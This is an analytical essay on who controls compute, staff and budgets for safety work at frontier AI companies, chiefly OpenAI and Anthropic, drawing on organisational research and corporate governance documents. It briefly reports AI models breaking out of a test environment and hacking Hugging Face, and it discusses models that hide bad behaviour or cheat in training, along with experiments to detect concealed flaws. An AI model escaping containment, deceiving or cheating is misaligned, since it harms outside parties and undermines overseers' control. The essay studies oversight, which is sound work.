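# Who Controls the Resources for Safety Work Inside Frontier AI Companies

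## The resources safety work needs and what it means to control them

A frontier AI company builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, names five developers as the best resourced: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's AI lab (Google DeepMind), Meta's AI lab, and xAI, which is now SpaceX's AI unit. Each uses many thousands of specialised chips to train its models, and more chips to run the finished models for customers. Each also employs people to keep the models from doing serious harm, and those people need chips, colleagues and money. The person who decides how much they get need not be the one with "safety" in their job title. The public record of who decides is much more detailed for OpenAI and Anthropic than for the other three.

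### What counts as safety work

Safety work means research, testing, monitoring and safeguards meant to stop AI models from causing serious harm, as distinct from work that makes the models more capable. Anthropic, for example, has an Alignment team that studies the risks of models and looks for ways to keep future ones helpful, honest and harmless. Its Interpretability team tries to understand how language models work internally, and its Frontier Red Team examines what the newest models mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. Other safety work doesn't produce papers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes classifiers, which are automated filters that check Claude's inputs and outputs in real time and block things like malware development. These filters use chips for as long as Claude is on sale.

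Plenty of work serves both safety and capabilities. Anthropic early on listed "scaling supervision", roughly the search for ways to oversee AI systems as they grow more capable, among the safety directions it found most exciting. Better supervision catches a model that cheats, but it also gives the trainers a more accurate signal of what good work looks like, which makes the model better at its job. A test of how well a model can break into computers also serves both purposes, because the safety team reads the score as a warning and the training team can read it as progress. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* expects that most research will mix safety and capabilities, and that a regulator would find the two very hard to separate.

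Anyone who counts safety work has to pick a rule for what qualifies, and people pick different ones. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety, though they concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. Anthropic's rule looks looser. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, the company counts work as capability work when it advances safety and capability equally. On the natural reading, a project that is mostly about safety but slightly improves the model's capabilities would be safety work at Anthropic and capabilities work for Dean and Larsen.

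The choice of denominator matters as well. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a company that puts 64% of its compute into capabilities research, 4% into other research and 4% into safeguard classifiers, with the rest serving customers or sitting idle. If all the "other research" is safety research, the company could honestly report its safety share as 4% (safety research out of all compute), 8% (with the classifiers added) or about 6% (safety research out of research compute only).

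### Chips, people and money

Epoch AI sorts AI companies' spending into compute for research and development, other compute, staff, and everything else. Compute here means processing capacity on AI chips, measured in chip-hours or operations. A safety team needs compute and staff directly, and it needs money mostly to pay for them.

Compute is the largest expense. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses. Compute is also the scarcest of the three resources, partly because new capacity takes time to obtain. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, an analysis of the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing. It can get more at short notice, but typically at a higher price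 per unit. Its customers want more than it can supply, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicts in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* that the world will not have enough compute to meet all the demand. A chip that is busy with one job cannot do another, so giving compute to one team leaves less for the others.

Compute is a bottleneck for only some safety work. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually takes less compute than training very large models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). A team that reads a model's transcripts by hand may gain more from one good researcher than from another thousand chips. But the AI Futures Project points out that some safety agendas need a great deal of compute, whether for experiments done in advance or for closer monitoring of models while they run.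 A small share of compute for safety is therefore weak evidence of neglect unless we know what the safety teams asked for.

### Four levels, and one experiment that has to pass them all

A company makes decisions about compute at four levels: the total it can buy or rent, the split between customers and research, the split among research teams, and requests made between budgeting rounds. This is a simplification. Companies may use other names for these levels, and the same few people may decide at several of them.

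A researcher might want to know whether her company's tools would catch a model that hides bad behavior. She plans to train several models with a concealed flaw and have colleagues look for it, which takes 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the experiment costs about $2.2 million. Anthropic's compute bill averaged roughly $1.5 billion a month in the first half of 2026, so at that scale she is asking for about a seventh of one percent of a month's spending. The company could afford the experiment, but her request could still be refused at every level for other reasons.

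A safety team can only use chips that exist and that its company holds. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five big developers together probably used less than half. That leaves capacity to bid for, but companies have to bid long before an experiment starts. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic has signed contracts worth roughly $800 billion, and under some of the largest it owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the chips. One supplier is SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, and either side can cancel that deal on 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in early 2027. If executives ordered too little a year and a half ago, or a data centre opens late, a safety researcher can lose her chips without anyone having looked at her proposal.

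Brockman has complained that demand for products such as image generation makes it hard for OpenAI to invest in research, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. If a popular launch takes chips from research, all research teams, including safety teams, have less compute to share. Anthropic's figures show that research doesn't have to be limited to the compute left over after serving customers. In the first half of 2026, when it had more demand than it could serve, the company spent at most 27% of its compute bill on serving paying customers and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. It is hard to tell how much of this was a choice, since Anthropic had ordered those chips before it knew how much customers would want.

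The remaining compute is for research, and Anthropic calls it AI R&D compute. A safety experiment competes for it with the training of the next model and with other safety projects. A researcher may go without because the executive who divides the pool gives safety too little, or because the head of safety has enough but prefers to spend it on something else. Only the executive's decision bears on how the company weighs safety against capability. Anthropic made a trade-off within safety in May 2026, when it moved the target date for the first phase of a project called "Moonshot R&D" from mid-May to the end of September to put the resources into another goal that it thought would do more for safety.

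**Requests between rounds.** Suppose the regular budget is gone and the researcher asks for spare capacity. OpenAI calls capacity it grants this way flex compute. Whoever handles the request can refuse it, grant only 500 chips, or grant chips only until a training run needs them back. If she loses the chips on day 20, she may have nothing usable. And if a delay means she gets them after the company has released the model she was worried about, her result can no longer affect that release.

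### Stopping, allocating and holding a title

None of the refusals above involved blocking anything dangerous. The power to stop is the ability to block or delay a training run or a release. The power to allocate is the ability to give chips, staff or money to a piece of work, or to take them away. Public discussion of AI safety tends to be about stopping, which is more dramatic. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* recounts how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks over the hacking abilities of its Astra model. According to the episode, OpenAI then released Astra although outside testers had told the company they could not tell whether it was safe.

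A person can hold one of these powers without the other. A safety officer who can veto releases may be unable to get 1,000 chips for a month, and a well-supplied safety team may have no say over what the company ships. The AI Futures Project treats the two powers separately, proposing a minimum share of compute for safety research and suggesting elsewhere in its plan that a named person inside the company should be able to withdraw a model from internal use. People rarely stop work because stopping is expensive, but they allocate resources every week. A pause also doesn't determine where the freed chips go. If they all go to serving customers, the safety teams gain time but no capacity. The two powers are still connected, because someone who can credibly threaten to hold up a release can use that threat to bargain for chips.

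Formal authority is the right to decide, given by a title, contract, charter or law, while real authority is effective control over decisions, regardless of who holds that right. A head of safety may formally own a compute budget but still need the head of research to agree before any job runs. An announced share of compute works much like a title. OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of its compute in 2023, but the team still had to obtain the chips.

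The mismatch can also favour a safety leader. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, leads much of its safety work. Under the plan Reuters described, the seven co-founders will decide by majority vote how to cast a share carrying 50.1% of the votes on key corporate matters. That could give McCandlish more influence than the safety role alone, though a vote on who sits on the board does not immediately provide anyone with chips.

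### Four questions to put to the evidence

Job titles and total budgets leave most of this open. Four more specific questions get closer to who is in control:

- Who proposes the division? Whoever writes the first draft sets the default, and a safety lead who only comments on it starts from someone else's numbers.
- Who approves it? This may be a chief executive or a committee, and approval may mean real scrutiny or a signature.
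- Who can refuse a request? Often this will be someone well below the person who approved the budget, such as a manager who runs the queue for spare chips.
- Who can reverse a decision? A grant that another executive can take back in the middle of an experiment is worth much less than one that only the original approver can undo.

Anthropic's public statement about delaying "Moonshot R&D" has a typical level of detail. The company gave the old date, the new date and its reason, but it wrote only "we decided" about who made the change, which answers none of the four questions.

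### Why outsiders see so little

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts by acknowledging that outsiders cannot see what happens inside AI labs. Budgets are among the details labs guard most closely. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware found no disclosure of how the company decides the split between training, research and serving. The omission is significant because a prospectus is about as full an account of its finances as a company ever gives outsiders.

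Outside evaluators with inside access may still be unable to publish much of what they learn. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used internal data and staff interviews to study how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious argument, and it would apply equally to a detailed compute budget, from which a rival could infer what a company is about to train.

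The amounts of resources given to safety work will probably become public before the names of the people who control them. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports on a post in which Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". That seems right, since a company can log chip-hours automatically, but those logs don't show whose requests for more were refused.

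Even the amounts are hard to compare because companies define safety work differently. Outsiders have tried to get around this by counting publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate, from the titles of the companies' research outputs, how likely each was to be about safety. It warns readers to discount the gap it found between Google DeepMind and the other two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, because adding a paper to an index is not the same as putting a post on the front page of a company's website. Counting titles also leaves out continuously running filters and monitoring that no one writes up, and it gives a month of work on 1,000 chips the same weight as an afternoon on one.

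## What research on organisations predicts about who controls a budget

Economists who study control over budgets have mostly asked when a boss really decides and when a subordinate does, while sociologists have asked why some departments get more than others. Both questions matter to a safety team because it answers to executives and competes with other research teams for chips.

### Why a board approves what it could reject

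In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) modelled a superior and a subordinate who must choose one project, or none, from several that look identical at the outset. Some projects would turn out so badly that neither person wants to choose without information, so each puts effort into finding out what the projects are worth, and either may fail. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite, and she approves it because she expects to gain something from it and might do worse by choosing uninformed. If neither is informed, they choose no project.

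The superior therefore decides in a fraction E of cases and the subordinate in (1−E)e, although the superior has the right to decide in all of them. With E = 0.2 and e = 0.8, the superior decides 20% of the time and the subordinate 64% (0.8 × 0.8). In the remaining 16%, neither makes an informed decision.

Aghion and Tirole had boards and managers in mind, among other pairs. Suppose the superior is the part-time board of an AI company and the subordinate is its research management, which works with the training plans every day. With these invented numbers, even directors who were neither lazy nor captured by management would approve its plan for the chips nearly two-thirds of the time, because rejecting a plan they can't evaluate would, on average, leave them worse off.

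Changing who holds the formal right would make little difference here. If the board gave that right to research management, management's share of decisions would rise from 64% to 80%. The extra 16 points are the cases where both sides know what the projects are worth, which are the only cases where the formal right determines whose preference wins.

Managers who expect the board to overrule them have less reason to investigate projects, so more scrutiny does not always help the board. Suppose the board doubles its chance of being informed from 0.2 to 0.4, and management's chance falls to 0.6 in response. Whether the board gains depends on how closely the two sides' aims match. Aghion and Tirole express this as α, the fraction of the board's best possible payoff that it can expect from management's favourite project.

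| | Board decides | Management decides | No informed decision | Board's payoff if α = 0.9 | Board's payoff if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.2, e = 0.8 | 20% | 64% | 16% | 78% of its best | 52% of its best |
| E = 0.4, e = 0.6 | 40% | 36% | 24% | 72% of its best | 58% of its best |

A board does better by leaving management alone when their aims are close, even ignoring the time directors would spend investigating, but it gains from investigating when their aims are further apart. Directors who care much more about safety than their research managers do should therefore investigate a good deal themselves.

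Overload and urgency both shift real authority towards the subordinate. A superior with too many matters to follow learns less about each one, and when a product's life is short, a long check uses up much of it. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who get involved only when the annual report reaches them usually have to approve it.

The subordinate may also prefer that the superior stay uninformed. In the model, he volunteers information only if the superior's favourite project would give him more than a fraction e of the payoff from his own favourite. If e is 0.8, research managers would help the directors understand the compute plan only if they expected the directors' choice to give them over 80% of the payoff from their own preferred plan. This is a reason to let a safety lead report directly to the board.

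An AI company differs from this model in several ways. Aghion and Tirole left hierarchies with more than two layers to future research, but a chief executive, a head of research and whoever runs the queue for chips may all stand between the board and a safety experiment. The safety lead doesn't appear in the model. A compute budget is also divided among many projects and decided again every few months. In the 16% of cases with no informed decision, a real company would still use its chips. It would probably keep the last split, which favours whoever did well last time.

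The assumption that an uninformed superior gains by approving matters even more. Aghion and Tirole point out that it follows from the payoffs they chose. If one project would seriously harm the superior, and the subordinate can supply evidence that she can check, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled that project out. A release decision can work this way, because directors can demand proof before a model ships even if they don't understand the model in detail. Decisions about how to split compute rarely work this way, because few people can identify in advance the harm that a smaller safety budget will cause. Formal rights are therefore probably more useful for stopping a release than for obtaining compute.

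### How departments at the University of Illinois got their money

Safety researchers also compete with colleagues at their own level, and much of the evidence on this competition comes from universities. In two studies published in 1974, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik followed 29 departments at the University of Illinois over 13 years. They examined what predicted each department's share of the general funds, which administrators could allocate more freely than restricted money.

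To measure power, the researchers asked each department head to rate every department, including their own, on an eight-point scale. They also counted each department's seats on the main university committees. A review of the work, *Some Theoretical Implications of Power, Resource Allocation, and Theories of Action* (Bell, 1985), reports a correlation of 0.61 between the ratings and total committee seats, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. This agreement is reassuring because department heads' opinions alone might reflect little more than gossip.

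Departments that taught more got more money, but power predicted a department's share even after Pfeffer and Salancik controlled for workload, national rank and number of faculty. The more powerful the department, the less closely its budget followed its teaching load.

Outside money was the best predictor of a department's power. The proportion of a department's faculty paid from outside grants and contracts correlated at 0.76 with its power rating, compared with 0.14 for the amount of undergraduate teaching. Bell suggests that the overhead from grants let departments with large grants reward others. Bell also suspects that these departments influenced the criteria for dividing the budget. Department heads ranked the number of graduate students as the best basis for dividing it, and departments with large grants could attract more of them.

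Power mattered most in allocating the scarcest resources. University fellowships for graduate students, which the heads rated both the scarcest and the most important of seven resources, correlated at 0.90 with seats on the university's research board. Summer fellowships for faculty, which were less scarce, correlated at only 0.31. The 0.90 figure probably overstates the effect of power, because the research board itself made some of the allocations. When power is measured by the heads' ratings instead of board seats, the correlations are 0.58 and 0.15, so the pattern holds but is much weaker.

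A later study by Pfeffer and Moore, which looked at the same 20 departments on two University of California campuses, shows more clearly how much money was at stake. Taking the coefficients that Bell reproduces at face value, ten more percentage points of the committee seats went with about two more points of the budget. Ten more points of student enrolment went with about five, so enrolment mattered more than committee power. Outside grants affected budgets partly through committee seats, and by that route ten more points of the grants went with only about 0.3 more points of the budget.

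Politics had a more visible effect on budgets when money was tight. *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making* (Hills and Mahoney, 1978) compared years of generous state funding at the University of Minnesota with the lean years 1971 to 1974. In the generous years, a unit's previous budget and its workload best predicted how much discretionary money it gained. In the lean years, workload was no longer a reliable predictor, and the units that gained were those with an advisory board of outsiders. Together, the measures explained only about a quarter of the variation in units' gains in either period.

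### Why some teams are hard to refuse

The strategic contingencies theory explains why grants might count for more than teaching. Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971) argued in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* that a department gains power when it copes with an uncertainty that troubles other departments, when nobody else can do its job, and when its work is central to theirs. They started from the French sociologist Michel Crozier's idea that power goes to those who control areas of uncertainty. Crozier had studied maintenance workers who removed information from the files and kept what they knew from the machine operators, which made the maintenance workers harder to predict and harder to do without.

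*Strategic Contingencies and Power in Networks of Internationally Dispersed R&D Facilities* (Medcof, 1997) separates two aspects of centrality. One is how many other units a team deals with in its work, and the other is immediacy, which is how soon the whole firm would stop if the team did. A payroll office has high immediacy, while a laboratory working on products for the next decade has very little, even if its staff are brilliant.

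Hickson's team tested the theory in small breweries and packaging factories that all had the same simple set of departments. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson recalled that the results were clear and easy to explain. Later support was weaker. For *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power* (1990), Saunders questioned 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version.

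Evidence from larger companies points the same way. In a study published in *Power in Organizations*, a volume from a 1969 conference, the sociologist Charles Perrow examined 12 manufacturers with at least 1,000 employees each. According to *Power within organizations* (2012), staff named sales as the most powerful department in 10 of the 12, and research and development almost always came last. Perrow attributed the power of sales to its position between the company and its customers. He had expected researchers to do better where the technology was uncertain, but they didn't. He thought that a department that already has power can steer the company towards problems that fall to that department to solve.

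This research should not be applied directly to AI companies. Anthropic uses most of its compute for purposes other than serving paying customers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its sales department runs the company. Perrow's point about steering may apply better. If the people who train models also define the company's most urgent problem, they will tend to choose one that requires more training.

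### Predictions for safety teams

According to Bell's summary, Pfeffer later wrote that people use power to get resources when the resource is scarce and important, someone has discretion over it, the decision is made in private, and nobody is sure of the right answer. Compute at a frontier AI company meets all these conditions, so the university findings should have some bearing on it.

A safety team should find it easier to get resources when a release cannot go ahead without it. If company policy requires a test before launch, a shortage of chips for that test delays revenue, so product managers have a reason to want the testers well supplied. The effect should shrink if the company can hire an outside tester or an executive can waive the requirement. Evidence that teams running compulsory tests wait as long for chips as other teams would count against the theory.

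The evidence on committee seats at Illinois suggests that it also helps a team to be represented where budgets are decided. A team should get more resources while a senior figure argues for it, as Ilya Sutskever did for OpenAI's Superalignment team, and less after that person leaves or loses influence. This prediction is relatively easy to check because senior departures are public and dated.

Few safety teams can bring in outside grants on the scale of a physics department, but they may have something else the company needs. They can attract researchers who would otherwise work elsewhere, reassure a large customer that a model won't misbehave, or produce methods that make models more useful, such as better ways to supervise training. Relying on these benefits to win funding could easily distort the work, because a company that funds safety for its commercial by-products may spend generously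 overall and still underfund projects that have none.

Teams whose work is useful only later should do worse at getting resources. If the group that runs the filters on today's model stopped work, the company would have a problem within a day, but customers would notice nothing that year if it lost the group studying how to control much more capable future models. Within one safety budget, filters and monitoring should therefore get chips more easily than long-range research, even if the company's leaders believe the long-range research matters more.

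The gaps should widen when chips are short, as they did between units in Minnesota's lean years. They should also be wider for requests made between budgeting rounds than for the regular budget, because whoever grants spare capacity has more discretion. In a thesis on power between departments, O'Byrne cites Pfeffer's observation that a finance office that pays out by a fixed formula has little power over the recipients. But people build commitments around extra money and soon can't do without it. If a safety team builds a long project on OpenAI's flex compute, whoever can withdraw the chips has power over the project.

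### Reasons to doubt the predictions

None of these researchers studied an AI company. A university department usually lasts for decades under the same name, and administrators can count its students. There is no comparable measure of how much safety work a company needs, so outsiders can't easily calculate what a safety team gets "beyond its workload", the calculation the Illinois study relied on. Compute budgets also grow far faster than university budgets did, and in Minnesota growth made the contest over budgets milder. But demand for chips has grown too, and researchers whose experiments are waiting in a queue may still feel that compute is scarce.

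Even in the universities, cause and effect are hard to separate. A rich department can hire more people, who then sit on more committees, so some of the apparent effect of power on money may arise because money brings power.

Founders may care about safety themselves. A chief executive who believes that a model could cause a catastrophe doesn't need pressure from a powerful safety team to fund its work. Some evidence suggests that leaders can limit the effect of departmental politics on budgets. When Chaffee repeated the Illinois analysis with ten years of data from 38 departments at Stanford, a department's power still predicted its budget, but less strongly. According to Bell, Stanford's provost's office judged requests against explicit criteria and kept that system in place by persuading people to accept the values behind it.

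In Aghion and Tirole's model, even a founder who cares deeply about safety approves what the head of research proposes if she hasn't looked into the compute plan. A founder who reads the training plans every week has a much higher E than a part-time director, so the 64% figure is far too high for her. A founder's conviction also makes the predictions harder to test. It might lead her both to set up a compulsory safety review and to give the safety team plenty of chips, and an outsider would wrongly conclude that the team got the chips because of the review.

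A proper test would need a record of who asked for compute and who got it. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but they warn that people stop proposing things they expect to lose. A safety researcher who has twice failed to get 1,000 chips may ask for only 100 the third time. If the company grants that request, the log will list it as fully met, even though she wanted more.

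## What governing documents let boards, trusts and safety officers decide

No AI company publishes a record of who asked for compute and who got it, but outsiders can read the documents that create formal authority: charters, share terms, agreements with state officials, and safety frameworks, which are company policies on the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. These documents are good evidence of who has the right to appoint people, to stop a training run or release, or to hand out chips, staff and money, but not of whether anyone has used that right. We depend on testimony and news reports for that, and both are scarce.

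Most of the rights in these documents are rights to appoint people or stop activities. A few clauses come close to giving a safety body resources, and the most generous is in an agreement OpenAI signed with California.

### OpenAI's Foundation and the people on its board

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, the Foundation held about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock. As long as it holds that stock, its board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also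 remove them.

These terms come from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed to settle the state's review of the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general obtained similar commitments. The company needs the Foundation's written approval for a short list of actions, such as changing its mission, selling material assets or creating new stock that can vote for directors. The Foundation could use this power to block a sale of the company, but the list does not cover how the company divides its chips.

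The right to appoint every director would be a stronger check if different people sat on the two boards. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which opposed the restructuring, found in September 2026 that Zico Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Both states had required a second such director within a year. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the requirement as at least two directors, including the head of the safety committee. After ten months, OpenAI hadn't named the second. The two directors it had added, who both run companies that are OpenAI customers, had joined both boards.

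Directors are unlikely to remove themselves over a dispute about safety research. Even when a board uses a power of removal, the decision can be reversed. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, and he was back within days.

### The Safety and Security Committee

Among the bodies at the five companies, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest written power to stop a release. It is a committee of the Foundation's board, chaired by Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives what its directors receive. Under the memorandum, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI also promised a contract giving the committee an effective right to approve the company's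 actions on safety and security.

The committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", which includes training, but the memorandum mentions halting only in connection with releases. Whether Kolter could stop a training run already under way probably depends on the contract, which OpenAI hasn't published. OpenAI also hasn't publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security matter.

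That definition could matter a great deal for compute. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests. If the split of chips between safety research and product training is such an issue, that rule applies and the committee can claim a right to approve the result. If the split is ordinary business, the rule doesn't apply and the committee has no such claim. OpenAI probably considers it ordinary business. The memorandum ties the approval right to the committee's practice before the restructuring, and there is no public evidence that the committee approved compute budgets then.

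Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its requests for more data had held up models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. This is fairly good evidence that the committee uses its power over releases, since he was under oath and gave a number. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, or why. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asks only for delays they can easily accept.

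The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. In Aghion and Tirole's model, overseers in this position usually approve what managers bring them. The committee's right to halt a release is also of little use if members don't know there is a problem, and it is unclear how much managers tell them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, but did not say whether the committee had heard about the earlier containment failures.

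### The Safety Advisory Group

Inside OpenAI, a body of staff called the Safety Advisory Group assesses how risky a model is. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety framework, the group determines whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI (2025) described the group as making recommendations to leadership, so executives make the decision. None of these tasks gives the group control over chips or staff.

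The group's position has become less secure. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with a California law and a European code of practice. The new framework does not assign the group those responsibilities, according to Not For Private Gain, and breaches of the new framework, not the older one, expose OpenAI to penalties under the California law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* presents the two frameworks as complementary and commits OpenAI to keep using the older one. Even so, OpenAI could probably sideline the group without risking those penalties, though it would depart from its own policy.

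In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). That month, OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, which dated from April 2025 and did not reflect that the company and the nonprofit had become separate bodies.

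OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions, which leaves someone else to choose which ones it sees. OpenAI has also begun to extend such checks to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that the company should require structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. If OpenAI turns these guidelines into rules, whoever judges that documentation will be able to stop training runs.

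### The clause in which OpenAI promises resources

Paragraph 13 of the memorandum comes closer to a budget than anything else OpenAI has publicly agreed to. It requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs to support its mission, such as advanced research, models, tools and the company's own employees. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* lists similar access among Delaware's terms.

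On a generous reading of the clause, the Foundation could demand ten of OpenAI's researchers and 1,000 chips for a month to check whether the company's monitoring works, even if the chief executive objected. The clause doesn't mention chips, but its list of examples is explicitly incomplete.

In practice the clause is weaker. The resources are for the Foundation's own use, so it probably couldn't invoke the clause to move chips from a product team to a safety team inside the company. Any dispute would also go to a board whose members nearly all sit on the other side's board. And the Foundation may not want safety researchers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part that ensures safety.

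The detailed contract behind paragraph 13 is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the Foundation has ever asked for anything under it beyond ordinary support.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has no nonprofit parent. Its outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees hold a single share of Class T stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, that share generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the board.

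The Trust acquired this majority in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trustees to choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised enough money. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business. Under the versions of Anthropic's safety framework in force in 2024 and 2025, the company also consulted them on changes to the framework and, before releasing a model, sent them reports on its capabilities and safeguards.

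The trustees therefore have only indirect influence over compute. They have no vote on general shareholder matters, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes that they can't dismiss the chief executive directly. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the normal chain of command, in which a board chooses and oversees the chief executive, who hires and manages the staff with the other leaders. A trustee who thought safety researchers were short of compute could choose directors who agreed. Those directors could press Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to order the change. This might work over a year or two, but it would be too slow for a researcher who needs chips this month.

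The trustees would first have to find out about the shortage. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Trust had four members and an empty seat in October 2026. The members were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judges the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair for budgets, because these trustees are well qualified to notice a reckless chief executive but would probably need help to see that an alignment team had too few chips.

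**Who can change the Trust.** Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, which predates the prospectus, objected that the details were unclear and that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

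The prospectus shifts the worry from outside investors to insiders. Mowshowitz reads it as letting the co-founders overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the co-founders will receive a separate class of stock, Class E, which has no economic value and carries votes only on certain limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the trustees' independence depends partly on the people they are supposed to oversee. Some employees joined Anthropic for its stance on safety and might protect the Trust by refusing to vote with the co-founders, but nobody will know until such a vote takes place.

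### The founders' votes at Anthropic

The co-founders' 50.1% of the votes comes from a single share of Class F stock, which a company they jointly own will hold. The share carries votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it. Lichtenberg explains that if the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses once the number of continuing founders has been below three for 90 days, whereas the Trust's share has no expiry date.

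Class F is mainly a defence against outside shareholders. The founders' influence over chips comes from their jobs. Dario Amodei is chief executive and his sister Daniela is president, so either can affect a compute budget without calling a vote.

The prospectus also describes committees of Anthropic's board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that two outside directors make up its safety and risk committee: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee's membership doesn't show whether it can veto releases or only hears a briefing each quarter. Daniela Amodei, who is part of Anthropic's management, sits on the nominating and governance committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors there, but Anthropic is exempt because its board is controlled by the Trust, which exists to restrain management.

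### The officer for the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, created the internal post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post from Sam McCandlish in October 2024. Under that month's version of the policy, the officer's duties included approving training and deployment decisions based on assessments of the model's capabilities and safeguards, so the officer could block training runs as well as releases.

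The same list of duties included overseeing how the company carried out the policy and ensuring that this work had sufficient resources. Of the safety officer job descriptions discussed here, this one comes closest to granting a power to allocate resources. But the policy set no amount, and the duty covered only the tests and safeguards that the policy called for, which leaves out most long-range research. The policy also doesn't show whether an officer ever used the duty to get chips from an unwilling manager. Kaplan probably wouldn't need to, given his other posts, but a successor who was neither a founder nor a chief scientist might need the clause badly.

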